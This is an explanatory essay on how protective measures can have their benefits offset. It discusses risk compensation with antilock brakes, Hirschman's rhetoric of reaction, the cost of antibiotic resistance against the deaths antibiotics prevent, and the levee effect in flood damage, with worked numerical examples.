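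He recalls a colleague who demonstrated antilock brakes to him on an icy back road. Someone who has just bought such brakes may seek out ice to try them, but few drivers would keep doing so for years. New owners may also overestimate what the brakes can do until they have had a few frightening skids.

The offset could also be larger when a technology is new because of who buys it first. Tenner noticed that the early buyers of antilock brakes tended to be risk-takers. Suppose that risk-takers account for a fifth of the deaths the brakes could prevent, and that they cancel the whole benefit by driving faster, while other drivers cancel only a tenth of it. As long as only risk-takers own the brakes, the offset is 100%. Once every car has them, the offset falls to 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%, or 28%, even though no driver has become more careful. Comparing early buyers with other drivers could make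 the brakes look even worse, because risk-takers have more accidents whatever they drive. The right baseline is the number of accidents the early buyers would have had in their old cars.

If drivers learn about a safety device as they learned about the roads after Sweden and Iceland switched to driving on the right, Wilde's theory implies that the offset should start low and climb towards 100% as they discover how well the device protects them. Tenner's account implies that it should start high and fall. Data on the same drivers over several years could therefore distinguish between the two.

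Tenner adds a less hopeful case, the football helmet, which cushions shocks to the brain but cannot prevent the chronic brain disease that repeated blows cause. This limit alone is not a revenge effect, but there would be one if players hit one another harder or more often because they were wearing helmets.

### Rosa's objection and Tenner's reply

Tenner's optimism would be easier to assess if he had looked as hard for good surprises as for bad ones, as Eugene Rosa wanted. But in his reply to Rosa in Invention & Technology, Tenner argued that the two kinds have different origins. He wrote that good surprises "reflect the ability of human creativity to respond to the unexpected", while bad ones reflect people's limited ability to foresee how technical, biological and social systems will interact.

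The Rolamite, which Tenner described in his interview with the magazine, shows what he meant. Donald Wilkes invented this bearing or switch, made of two rollers with a band around them, at Sandia Laboratories in the 1960s, and left his job to start a company to sell it. One engineer called it the second-best way to do everything. It was too expensive for simple uses, and solid-state electronics took over the sophisticated ones. But it later proved an excellent sensor for automobile air bags, which did not exist when Wilkes invented the device. Engineers had to recognise that an unsuccessful device suited a new purpose, so this use did not follow automatically from the invention.

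The distinction is useful but incomplete. Smith's invisible hand, which Rosa cites, produces a good result without anyone having to notice an opportunity. Conversely, some bad surprises come from creativity, as when car thieves turn to carjacking, or when people find harmful uses for whatever is easy to use, which Tenner's 2025 essay calls "deviant ingenuity".

Nobody has counted whether good or bad surprises are more common. In Bocconi University's essay, Mokyr says most unexpected effects are probably negative, while Tenner wrote in 2025 that chance events have as much potential for good as for catastrophe. Even a full count would not show how much of their benefit protective measures lose, because many good surprises are unrelated to a technology's original purpose.

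Tenner also told Rosa why he had left out social policy. Conservatives say that welfare perpetuates poverty, and their opponents say that free markets promote monopoly. If he had included social policy, he would have been "refereeing dozens of debates" and pleased neither side. Hirschman had already addressed those debates.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) is an early version of the argument in his *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Attacks on the American welfare state had prompted him to look at how earlier generations opposed the French Revolution and the spread of the vote. He found the same three objections each time.

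Under the perversity thesis, a measure worsens the problem it is meant to solve. If a government sets a maximum price for bread, suppliers may divert flour to other uses and sell some bread on the black market, so the average price goes up. Under the futility thesis, the measure changes only the surface of society and leaves its deep structures as they were. Under the jeopardy thesis, the measure may achieve its aim but endangers something valuable that people have already won. Opponents of extending the vote warned that it would put individual liberty at risk.

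For a measure meant to reduce harm, perversity means an offset above 100%, and futility means an offset of exactly 100%. Wilde's homeostasis is therefore a futility thesis, at least for accidents per hour or per head. Jeopardy is a loss to some other good, so the offset does not measure it. Hirschman thought the usual outcome was a partial offset, in which "some positive margin survives".

Perversity and futility contradict each other, because a reform cannot both push society strongly in the wrong direction and fail to move it. Hirschman observes that different critics therefore generally make the two arguments. One critic can still use them in turn. The blog Waggish describes futility as a fallback for someone who can no longer maintain that welfare makes more people poor, but can still say that it does no good. The two positions are consistent if the critic claims only that at least 100%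 of the benefit is offset. But evidence for one thesis may count against the other. If poor relief greatly changes how much people work, for example, it is hard to argue that relief changes nothing.

Critics also use "futile" to mean "small". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, warns against this with the example of an antismoking programme that prevents 1,000 premature deaths a year. The programme would prevent only a small fraction of the roughly 480,000 deaths that smoking causes annually in the United States, but if each life is worth $10 million, as Sunstein assumes, the benefit is $10 billion a year. If the programme's designers expected to prevent 1,000 deaths, none of the expected benefit has been offset.

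### Why Hirschman distrusted claims of perversity

Hirschman believed that the perversity argument appeals to people for reasons unrelated to its truth. It is simple and surprising, and it flatters whoever makes it, because they alone appear to see where ordinary people's efforts will lead.

He also argued that perversity is only one of many possible outcomes. Some unintended consequences are welcome, and some measures have hardly any. For example, people are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. Where people do respond in a way that reduces a measure's benefit, he expected them to cancel only part of it. Seat belts might make some drivers less vigilant, but he thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. Governments also make most policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of detecting and correcting a perverse effect.

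The English Poor Laws are one of his main historical examples. The Speenhamland scheme of 1795 used public relief to supplement low wages, particularly in farming. It helped keep the peace and sustain food production at home during the Napoleonic Wars. After the wars, critics argued that the scheme rewarded idleness and so made more people poor enough to claim relief. In 1833 the writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws "the arch-creator of distress".

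Parliament acted on this argument in the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which made the workhouse the only form of assistance and aimed to deter people from asking for it. According to an account based on the radical writer William Cobbett, workhouses confined the poor, dressed them in special clothes and separated them from their families. When inmates died, their bodies could be sent for dissection.

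The new system soon provoked fierce opposition. Benjamin Disraeli told voters in 1837 that it announced to the world "that in England poverty is a crime", and Charles Dickens attacked it in *Oliver Twist*. Demonstrations and riots followed, and officials never fully applied the act, especially in the north. Hirschman argues that this experience discredited the perversity argument for a long time, which may partly explain why welfare legislation later emerged fairly smoothly in England. The argument eventually returned in the United States, where Charles Murray wrote in *Losing Ground* (1984) that Americans had tried to provide more for the poor "and produced more poor instead".

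The episode shows that acting on a claim of perversity can do great damage, but it doesn't show whether the claim was true. Testing the claim would require an estimate of how many people would have been poor between 1795 and 1834 without the wage supplements. Hirschman offers no such estimate and says he is not trying to judge the substance of the arguments against welfare.

Hirschman had examined the facts in an earlier case, Colombia's Law 200 of 1936, a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it did the opposite, because landowners evicted their tenants, who became landless labourers. Hirschman grew suspicious because conservatives and radicals alike repeated this story almost automatically. After studying the historical record, he became certain that they had unjustly defamed the law and that it had achieved several useful things. This is better evidence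 for his view than the Poor Laws, but it is a single case, and he chose it because he already doubted the story.

### What would settle the dispute

People repeat true warnings as well as false ones, so the long history of the perversity argument does not refute it. Reviewing the 1991 book in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, the political theorist John Dunn (1991) accepts that people readily misapply all three arguments but adds that these arguments may sometimes be urgent warnings. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy, and Dunn notes that in the short term Burke happened to be right. Dunn also thinks Hirschman was wrong to use Burke as a leading example of perversity. In Dunn's view, Burke mainly feared that rebuilding the whole state would destroy existing civil rights, which is a jeopardy argument.

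Reformers also have stock arguments, such as the claims that inaction is dangerous and that one reform will always reinforce another. Hirschman gave them a chapter of his book and later wrote in The American Prospect that some bear "a distinct family likeness" to the reactionary ones. If repetition discredited an argument, it would discredit these too. Dunn sees a bias for hope in Hirschman and remarks that such a bias is no more likely to lead to the truth than a bias for despair.

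The larger gap in Hirschman's case is that he says perverse effects occur less often than people claim, but documents only the claims and doesn't count the effects. His point about learning gives a reason to expect few lasting reversals, but only where the harm appears soon enough for policymakers to connect it with the measure, so it is less reassuring about a hazard that builds up for decades.

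Sunstein's answer is to test each claim. He studies nudges, which steer people's choices without restricting them, and he accepts that a few have backfired. Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, for example, have argued that automatic enrolment in workplace pensions often reduces total saving, because the default contribution may be only 3% of pay. Suppose that 50 of 100 equally paid employees would join on their own and save 8%. If automatic enrolment brings in 90 people but leaves them all at 3%, total saving falls from 4 salaries a year to 2.7. Sunstein calls such cases rare, but he does not give a figure either.

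To test these views against the pessimists', researchers would need a list of protective measures chosen without regard to their results, such as every safety rule one agency issued over twenty years. They would estimate each measure's baseline and offset, counting harm to everyone, not only users. If Wilde is right, offsets in accidents per hour or per head will cluster around 100% for measures that leave people's target level of risk unchanged. If Tenner and Hirschman are right, most offsets will fall well below 100%. Frequent offsets above 100% would support the perversity thesis.

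Researchers would also have to repeat the estimates over many years. Early figures could overstate the offset if people are reckless with new devices, or understate it if resistance or a stored hazard takes decades to develop.

Even a reliable count would leave room for disagreement, because the size of the harm matters as well as its frequency. Suppose that nine measures each save 10 lives a year and a tenth causes 200 deaths a year. Most of the measures work, but together they result in 110 more deaths a year. Perrow was concerned with rare and very large accidents, and a list covering only a few decades might not include one.

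## Antibiotics and resistant bacteria

Antibiotics allow a test of these rival views because doctors have used them for more than 80 years and researchers have estimated how many people now die because of resistance. Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from growing, and people adopted them to prevent illness and death from infection. Resistance works directly against that purpose, so Tenner counted it among his regenerating effects. So far, resistance has cancelled only part of the overall benefit of antibiotics, but nearly all of the benefit for a few infections.

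### How selection produces resistance

Selection for resistance begins with variation among bacteria, which arises from small errors they make when copying their DNA. In a large population, a few cells may happen to tolerate a drug they have never encountered. Some bacteria could resist penicillin before it first became available as a medicine in the United States in 1943. *The Silent Pandemic* describes how the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain identified a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in 1940 whose enzyme could inactivate penicillin. When they kept a penicillin solution with an extract of the bacteria at 37°C for three hours, it lost all its power to stop bacterial growth, while a solution without the enzyme kept its full strength.

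The drug then raises the proportion of resistant cells. Suppose that 1 cell in 1,000 is resistant, and that resistant cells are twice as likely as susceptible ones to survive and multiply in each round of exposure. The ratio of resistant to susceptible cells starts at 1 to 999 and doubles every round. Resistant cells make up only 3% of the population after five rounds, but 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Resistance can therefore spread for a long time before doctors notice it, and then quickly make the drug unreliable. A drug that killed 99% of the susceptible cells and none of the resistant ones would multiply the ratio by 100 each round, and resistant cells would make up 91% of the population after two rounds.

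Bacteria can also acquire resistance from unrelated cells, whereas beetles in a sprayed field can pass their tolerance only to their offspring. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids, which they can copy and pass to neighbouring cells, sometimes of a different species. A single plasmid may carry genes for resistance to several drugs, so that using any one of those drugs favours resistance to them all.

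Resistance often puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. A cell that uses energy to make a protective enzyme may grow more slowly than its neighbours. If resistant cells leave 10% fewer offspring than other cells in each round without the drug, the odds that a cell is resistant fall by 10% a round. In the example, undoing the effect of ten rounds of exposure would take about 66 such rounds. Further mutations can reduce the disadvantage, and if they remove it, resistance need not decline at all.

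### Fleming's warning

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of bacterial resistance in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin (1945)*. In a passage quoted by ReAct, an organisation that works on antibiotic resistance, he said that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and that this had occasionally happened in patients. He feared that people would one day buy penicillin in shops and take too little of it.

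He had put the point more strongly in the New York Times that June. In remarks quoted in *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, he said that anyone who played thoughtlessly with penicillin was "morally responsible" for the death of a person who later caught the resistant microbe. Resistance began to emerge within ten years of penicillin's wide introduction, according to *The Landscape of Antibiotic Resistance* (Rosenblatt-Farrell, 2009).

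Fleming correctly predicted resistance, but his explanation of its cause was too narrow. According to *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, his story of the careless patient who takes too small a dose is accurate in few situations, and the throat infection he used as an example is not one of them. Selection requires only that resistant cells do better than susceptible ones, which can also happen at full doses. The drug also reaches harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin, which can later pass resistance genes to dangerous ones. Patients who finish every course as instructed therefore contribute to resistance too.

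### The deaths that antibiotics prevent

The sulfa drugs of the 1930s were the first effective treatment for several infectious diseases. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, estimated how many deaths the drugs prevented in the United States. Death rates were also changing for other reasons, so the economists compared diseases that the drugs could treat with diseases that they could not. For example, if deaths from a treatable disease fell by 40% after the drugs arrived and deaths from untreatable diseases fell by 15%, the method would treat 15% as the decline that would have happened anyway and the other 25 percentage points as the effect of the drugs. This works only if deaths in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

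Between 1937 and 1943, sulfa drugs reduced maternal deaths by an estimated 24 to 36%, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32%, and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65%. Total mortality fell by only 2 to 3% because most people died of other causes, and life expectancy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 years. White Americans benefited more than black Americans. These estimates cover one early family of drugs over six years, so they exclude the benefits of penicillin and later antibiotics.

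Death rates among patients support the same conclusion, although there is no comparison group. Shlaes and Bradford (2018) report in *Antibiotics—From There to Where?* that severe skin infections killed up to 15% of patients before sulfa drugs and 2% afterwards. About 30% of patients with pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* used to die. In 1941, just before penicillin, 80% of patients with *Staphylococcus aureus* in the bloodstream died, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*.

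Antibiotics also make other treatments possible. Seaton (2025), in *Fleming's legacy*, describes them as a scaffold for many medical innovations, including routine and emergency surgery. This benefit is hard to count because surgeons would probably have attempted fewer operations without antibiotics. Some patients who now survive surgery would have died of their untreated conditions, and infection records would not include those deaths.

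### The deaths that resistance causes

The most comprehensive figures for the loss come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates deaths and illness by cause for every country. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) covered 22 kinds of bacteria in 204 countries and territories. It estimated that resistance was responsible for 1.14 million deaths in 2021 by one definition and 4.71 million by another.

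The two definitions use different counterfactuals. Deaths *attributable* to resistance are those that would not have happened if every resistant infection had been a susceptible infection of the same kind. Deaths *associated* with resistance are those that would not have happened if the patients had had no infection. Suppose that 100 people catch a resistant infection and 30 die of it, whereas 20 would have died of a susceptible one. Then 10 deaths are attributable to resistance and 30 are associated with it. The associated deaths include the attributable ones, so adding the two figures counts some deaths twice. *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*, a report in The Straits Times, wrongly describes the 4.7 million associated deaths as "others".

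The appropriate definition depends on the remedy. A vaccine prevents the infection, so the number of deaths it could prevent is closer to the number of associated deaths. A new antibiotic makes the infection treatable but doesn't prevent it, so attributable deaths are the better guide. Attributable deaths are also the better measure of how much benefit antibiotics have lost, because some people who die of a resistant infection would also have died of a susceptible one.

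Deaths attributable to resistance rose from 1.06 million in 1990 to 1.20 million in 2019, but the world's population grew faster, so the rate fell from 19.8 to 15.5 per 100,000 people. Naghavi and colleagues separated the causes of the change in associated deaths over the same period. Their analysis refers to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

| Cause of change, 1990 to 2019 | Effect on annual associated deaths |
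|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Ageing of the population | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Change in the types of infection | −181,000 |
| Change in the bacteria responsible | +227,000 |
| Greater share of deaths involving resistance | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

The spread of resistance therefore added 675,000 deaths a year, less than a quarter of the fall in annual sepsis deaths. That fall was due to vaccines, clean water and better hospitals as well as antibiotics. But the share of sepsis deaths attributable to resistance rose from 6.4% to 8.5%, so infections became harder to treat.

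The researchers forecast that in 2050, 1.91 million deaths will be attributable to antibiotic resistance and 8.22 million associated with it. Attributable deaths would total 39.1 million between 2025 and 2050. The increase in deaths would come mainly from larger and older populations, and the researchers expect the age-adjusted rate of attributable deaths to fall from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. An influential earlier review had predicted 10 million deaths a year by 2050.

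All these figures depend heavily on statistical models. The researchers made estimates even for countries with no data, and the records they used to identify deaths involving sepsis came from only 23 countries. They also assumed that resistance raises a patient's risk of death by the same proportion at every age and in every country.

Surveillance data measure how common resistance is, but not how many people it kills. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. One in six common laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant, according to PAHO's press release *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). AMR Insights (2025) reports under the same title that up to one in three was resistant in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean,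 and one in five in Africa. WHO tracked 16 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug from 2018 to 2023, and resistance rose in over 40% of them, by an average of 5 to 15% a year.

### Why this is not a reversal

The baseline here is a world without antibiotics, which neither counterfactual describes. The 1.14 million attributable deaths are the additional deaths that antibiotics would prevent if all bacteria were susceptible. The offset is therefore these deaths divided by the total that antibiotics would prevent each year if there were no resistance. If that total were 5 million, the offset would be 23%, and antibiotics would still prevent 3.86 million deaths. The loss would be a reversal only if that total were below 1.14 million.

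The 5 million is only an illustration, since Naghavi and colleagues measured the burden of resistance rather than the benefit of antibiotics. One of their forecasts suggests that the remaining benefit is large. They forecast that 92 million fewer people would die between 2025 and 2050 if countries with poorer health services raised their treatment of severe infections and their access to antibiotics to a high standard by 2030. That is more than twice the deaths they expect resistance to cause. Better hospital care would account for some of the gain, but wider access to antibiotics would probably not help so much if the drugs had largely stopped working.

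Another, simpler reason to doubt that resistance has caused a reversal is that resistance alone only returns a patient to the baseline, as with the farmer's resistant beetles. The patient is worse off only if the resistant strain is more dangerous or if the patient would not otherwise have caught an infection. In the extreme case where none of the resistant infections would have occurred without antibiotics, the harm would be the 4.71 million associated deaths. There would then be a reversal only if antibiotics prevented fewer deaths than that among everyone else.

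Mirko Grmek, a physician who wrote a history of AIDS, speculated that suppressing bacteria lets viruses, perhaps including the AIDS virus, take their place. If he is right, antibiotics have also contributed to some deaths from viruses. Tenner mentioned the idea to Invention & Technology but called it unproved.

### Where the benefit is nearly gone

Resistance can cause a modest loss on average but a nearly complete loss for particular infections. The worst cases involve Gram-negative bacteria, which have an outer membrane that keeps many drugs out. Many doctors regard carbapenems as a last resort against them. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that deaths attributable to carbapenem resistance in these bacteria rose from 127,000 in 1990 to 216,000 in 2021. WHO gives its highest priority to resistant strains of *Acinetobacter baumannii* and of the Enterobacterales, a group that includes *E. coli*.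 It considers them difficult to treat and thinks new treatments are unlikely. For a patient infected with a strain that no available drug can treat, the offset is close to 100%.

The number of deaths from a resistant bacterium doesn't reliably show how much of the benefit of antibiotics has been lost. In 2021, 130,000 deaths were attributable to meticillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), more than to any other combination of bacterium and drug. But several other antibiotics still work against MRSA, so WHO ranks it below the carbapenem-resistant bacteria.

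Between 1990 and 2021, deaths attributable to resistance fell by 60% among children under five but rose by almost 90% among people aged 70 or over, partly because there are now more people that age. Older patients are also less able to tolerate the more toxic drugs that doctors may have to use when the usual one fails, and many vaccines protect them less well.

Many children still die because they cannot get adequate antibiotics, and sub-Saharan Africa, where access is limited, had the highest death rate attributable to resistance in 2021. Deaths from lack of access are not a revenge effect, because the drugs did not cause them.

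### Stewardship, prevention and new drugs

Stewardship, the restraint that Tenner recommended, means giving antibiotics only to patients who need them and choosing the drug and dose with care. In the earlier example, resistant cells reach half the population in ten rounds when the bacteria are exposed to the drug every round. If exposure drops to every second round, and resistant cells leave 10% fewer offspring in rounds without the drug, this takes about 24 rounds. Resistance would decline only if exposure fell to about one round in eight. Moderate restraint can therefore greatly slow the drug's loss of effectiveness, but resistance still rises.

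This makes national figures hard to interpret. England recorded 21,129 resistant bloodstream infections in 2025, about 406 a week, despite declining antibiotic use in its health service, according to Qazinform's *Patients still at risk as antibiotic resistance plans fall short*. That total does not show that stewardship failed, because England might have had more infections if doctors had kept prescribing as before. A fall in deaths from resistance can be just as hard to interpret. Global deaths attributable to resistance fell slightly between 2019 and 2021, and doctors in rich countries wrote fewer antibiotic prescriptions in 2020. But people were also washing their hands more and keeping apart, and COVID-19 killed some patients who might otherwise have died of bacterial infections.

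Naghavi and colleagues describe antibiotic stewardship, screening, and precautions around infected patients as effective ways to reduce the risk of MRSA infection. Treating carriers to remove the bacteria has also reduced serious infections in selected groups. Hospitals have fewer proven methods against carbapenem-resistant bacteria, and many of the recommended measures are extensions of those that worked against MRSA.

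In WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026), 173 countries reported having a plan against antimicrobial resistance, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries had both funded and fully implemented one. Only 36% had a national laboratory equipped to test for resistance in selected bacteria and fungi. Without a test, a doctor may have to guess which drug will work and may prescribe one the patient does not need.

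Preventing infections avoids this difficulty, because a person who does not fall ill needs no antibiotic. Vaccines and clean water reduce both resistant and susceptible infections, as well as the antibiotic exposure that favours resistance. Among children under five, deaths attributable to resistant *Streptococcus pneumoniae* fell from 158,000 in 1990 to 35,100 in 2021. Vaccination expanded and sanitation improved over the same period, and Naghavi and colleagues consider this important evidence for prevention. Resistance played a growing part in the sepsis deaths that remained, so the decline did not come from the drugs becoming effective again.

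New drugs could restore some of that power. The researchers modelled a steady supply of new antibiotics against Gram-negative bacteria and found that it would avert 11.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, or 28% of the deaths they otherwise expect resistance to cause. They assumed that the drugs would halve the burden from these bacteria by 2036, and did not estimate how likely companies are to develop such drugs. Most drugs in the later stages of development are variants of existing types, against which some bacteria already have defences. Resistance to a new antibiotic often appears before the drug goes on sale.

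## Levees and flood damage

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It can lose its benefit even if it stays as strong as ever, because people may build more behind it, where a flood too large for the levee will reach the new buildings. Researchers have found a good deal of evidence that people do build more, but it is much less certain that flood damage is higher than it would have been without the levee.

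### What Gilbert White claimed

Flood researchers usually trace the idea to the geographer Gilbert White, who wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that floods may be acts of God, "but flood losses are largely acts of man". He argued that in most places the rivers had changed little while people had moved into their path. He estimated that floods in the United States destroyed at least $75 million of property and killed about 83 people each year.

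The federal government usually asked whether engineering works would save more than they cost. White wanted it to compare all possible responses, including better warnings, stronger buildings, insurance and moving to higher ground.

Later writers credit White with a stronger claim about levees than he made in his 1945 book. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, introducing an interview with him, says his work demonstrated that flood control structures can increase damage when people develop the land behind them. From what he called "meager evidence", White suggested in the book that reservoirs and channel improvements might attract enough building to raise average annual losses unless land-use rules accompanied them. He did not extend this warning to levees, which he wrote "apparently do not cause major changes in land use in urban areas". His objection to levees was that overtopping causes the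 greatest possible loss, whereas a reservoir still reduces a flood that exceeds its capacity.

According to Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, White and his associates found in a later report that over-optimistic developers moved onto floodplains once engineering works began. In 1995 Graham Tobin called this the "levee effect". Raymond Burby's "safe development paradox", from 2006, is broader and includes insurance and building codes that make dangerous land seem safe. *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences* (Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2018) brings these ideas together with a third label, the "safety dilemma". It reviews the arguments and proposes research but does not measure the effect.

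### How fewer floods can lead to a larger disaster

Suppose a river has a 1 in 10 chance of flooding a town in any year. Someone who lives there for 30 years has a 96% chance of seeing at least one flood. If a levee reduces the annual chance to 1 in 100, the 30-year chance falls to 26%, so most long-term residents never see a flood. They have less reason to keep sandbags, buy insurance or store valuables upstairs.

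Land behind a levee also becomes more attractive to builders, since it is flat, near the water and nearly always dry. In St. Louis County, Missouri, commercial properties behind a levee meant to hold back a 500-year flood sold at no statistically significant discount compared with those outside the floodplain, according to *The Value of Levee Protection to Commercial Properties*. Buyers may still have considered the risk, because a 1 in 500 chance of flooding each year would justify only a small discount, which sales data might not reveal.

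Even a recent flood may not deter people from building on floodplains for long. The Midwestern flood of 1993 damaged 70,000 buildings and caused more than $12 billion of damage. Davidson's *How Quickly We Forget* found that just over a decade later, more than $2.2 billion of new homes and businesses stood on land in the St. Louis region that had been under water in 1993.

As property accumulates behind a levee, raising the levee becomes easier to justify, and the added height makes the land seem even safer. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* describes this as infrastructure lock-in. Meanwhile, the danger builds up unnoticed, much as fuel does in a forest without small fires.

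In an extreme case, many people moved to the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh after new levees were built there in 1964. In November 1970 a tropical cyclone drove water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. The levees presumably put more people in danger, but the death toll alone does not show how many of them would have lived somewhere equally exposed without the levees.

### Why the baseline decides the verdict

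Flood engineers compare levees by expected annual damage, the chance of a flood in any year multiplied by the damage it would do. For simplicity, the table counts all the property a flood reaches as destroyed.

| Situation | Property at risk | Annual chance of a flood | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, without a levee | $10m | 1 in 10 | $1m |
| Levee, no new building | $10m | 1 in 100 | $0.1m |
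| Levee, heavy new building | $100m | 1 in 100 | $1m |
| No levee, some new building | $50m | 1 in 10 | $5m |

The levee should have saved an average of $0.9 million a year compared with today's damage, but it saves nothing, an offset of 100%. Each disaster also causes ten times as much damage, which may be worse for a town that could recover from losing $10 million but not $100 million.

But today's damage is the right baseline only if the town would have stopped growing without the levee. If property would have reached $50 million anyway, the baseline is $5 million a year. The levee should then have saved $4.5 million a year but actually saves $4 million, an offset of only 11%. The two calculations differ only in the assumed growth without the levee.

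A levee that cuts the chance of a flood tenfold increases expected flood damage only if more than ten times as much property is built behind it as would have been built there without it.

The threshold is lower if the floods that the levee stops are mild. Suppose that each year there is a 9% chance of a shallow flood, which destroys a tenth of the property, and a 1% chance of a deep one, which destroys half. Expected damage is 1.4% of the property each year. A levee that stops only the shallow floods reduces this to 0.5%, so it does net harm if property exceeds 2.8 times the baseline. If people behind the levee are also unprepared, so that a deep flood destroys 70% of their property, the threshold falls to twice the baseline.

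### What studies of American levees have found

Governments often build levees where they expect growth, so it is difficult to tell how much development a levee causes. A researcher who simply compared a town before and after its levee was built would attribute all the later development to the levee.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared the change in home building in areas that gained levees with the change in areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of home building by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

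Building new homes 50% faster is a large response, but probably too small for a reversal in most places, because the total number of homes can never exceed 1.5 times what it would have been. In the example with shallow and deep floods, this produces an offset of 28%, or 61% if people are also unprepared. A reversal would require a levee that reduces risk much less than in that example, or a response far above average. However, the estimate counts homes rather than their value, so larger or more expensive houses could raise the offset.

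A levee increases the property at risk if it draws builders away from high ground, but reduces it if it draws them away from unprotected parts of the floodplain. White thought levees discouraged dense building in the unprotected zones. If some of the building came from the comparison areas, the 50% figure also overstates how much new building the levees caused overall.

In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues studied levees across the United States. They combined data on thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-use records, aligned the records by the year each levee was built, and compared urban growth on the protected floodplain with growth in the surrounding county. They report in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* that growth accelerated more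 on the floodplain than in the county, especially in the central and western United States.

In some counties, growth instead slowed after construction. Comparing the floodplain with the county accounts for growth that affected the whole area, but not for growth that planners had already intended for the floodplain. The researchers acknowledge that they measured urban expansion rather than flood risk, so their results cannot show that damage increased.

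Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, go further in separating the effect of levees from growth that would have happened anyway. They studied the levees built after the Flood Control Act of 1936, which protected about 5% of the country's land. They compared neighbourhoods on either side of the protected area's boundary over several decades. These neighbourhoods share a city and a local economy, so they are more comparable than whole counties.

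House prices rose on the protected side relative to the unprotected side, but population density rose in some versions of the analysis and fell in others, so the evidence for crowding behind these levees is mixed. Higher prices don't show that a flood would do more damage, because much of the increase may be in the value of the land, which survives a flood.

In their simulations, a levee that lasts for only one period and is never replaced can attract people for more than five decades. The early gains turn into losses as the protection wears away and the people remain. These losses could occur even if the levee worked perfectly at first, because a larger population would then face the original chance of a flood.

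### Protected and unprotected banks in Bangladesh

Since the 1960s, a levee has run along the west bank of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh but not the east bank, which allows an unusually direct comparison. *The levee effect along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh* (2019) compares the two banks to test whether the levee effect, which researchers had observed in rich countries, also occurs in a poor one.

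Population density has grown faster on the protected west bank. Over the past 30 years, it rose by 22 people per square kilometre a year in Shahjadpur, compared with 10 in Nagarpur on the east bank. The towns of Sirajganj and Gaibandha grew at similar rates before the levee was built, but Sirajganj, which has the stronger protection, then grew much faster.

In 2017 the Jamuna reached a record height and flooded both banks. The water covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land, 59% and 55%. According to government figures, 3 per 100,000 people died in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. In Sirajganj the rate was 2 per 100,000, compared with 1 in the less protected town of Gaibandha.

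These rates are consistent with the idea that people behind levees prepare less, but they rest on very few deaths. There were roughly three among about 111,000 people in the protected rural area and one or two among about 146,000 in the unprotected one. A single boat accident could account for the difference. The figures also cover only one extreme flood, whereas a fair comparison would include the ordinary years, when the levee kept people dry and the protected areas suffered less damage. Those areas have also had more investment and better access to electricity. The Jamuna data are good evidence that more people settle behind levees, but only weak evidence that those people are more likely to die in an extreme flood. They don't show that levees do more harm than good over the long run.

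### The latest review

In *When risk reduction backfires*, Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026) reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and the safe development paradox published between 2001 and November 2025. They judged that 39 of the studies (69.6%) provided conclusive evidence of the effect. Only three (5.4%) found that it was absent or that something had reduced it. For example, residents below a dam in Brisbane who had lived through earlier disasters did not feel safe and continued to take precautions.

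The reviewers accepted three kinds of evidence: more building in protected areas, less preparation by residents, and greater damage in rare floods. All three can occur even if levees reduce average damage, so the 69.6% figure does not mean that seven in ten levees increase flood damage. Researchers also tend to study places where they suspect the effect, so the sample has the same weakness as Tenner's collection of cases.

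In 42.9% of the studies, researchers looked only at how many people or how much property were in the danger zone. Fusinato and colleagues argue that this alone cannot confirm the effect, because people there may have prepared well. The problem is becoming more common, and affected 68.8% of the papers from 2024 and 2025.

### Water pushed onto other land

A levee can also increase flood damage even if no one builds behind it. A river that can no longer spread over one bank rises higher elsewhere. White reported that neighbouring districts along the Illinois and Yazoo rivers had built levees in competition with one another. The levees narrowed the channel and raised flood crests several feet above the expected height, which made other levees less useful and deepened the floods on unprotected land.

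Levees can send extra water to nearby areas, which is one of Tenner's rearranging effects. Studies limited to protected land will miss it. In the United States, homes in the areas that receive this water lose about 1% of their value, and the losses fall more heavily on poorer households.

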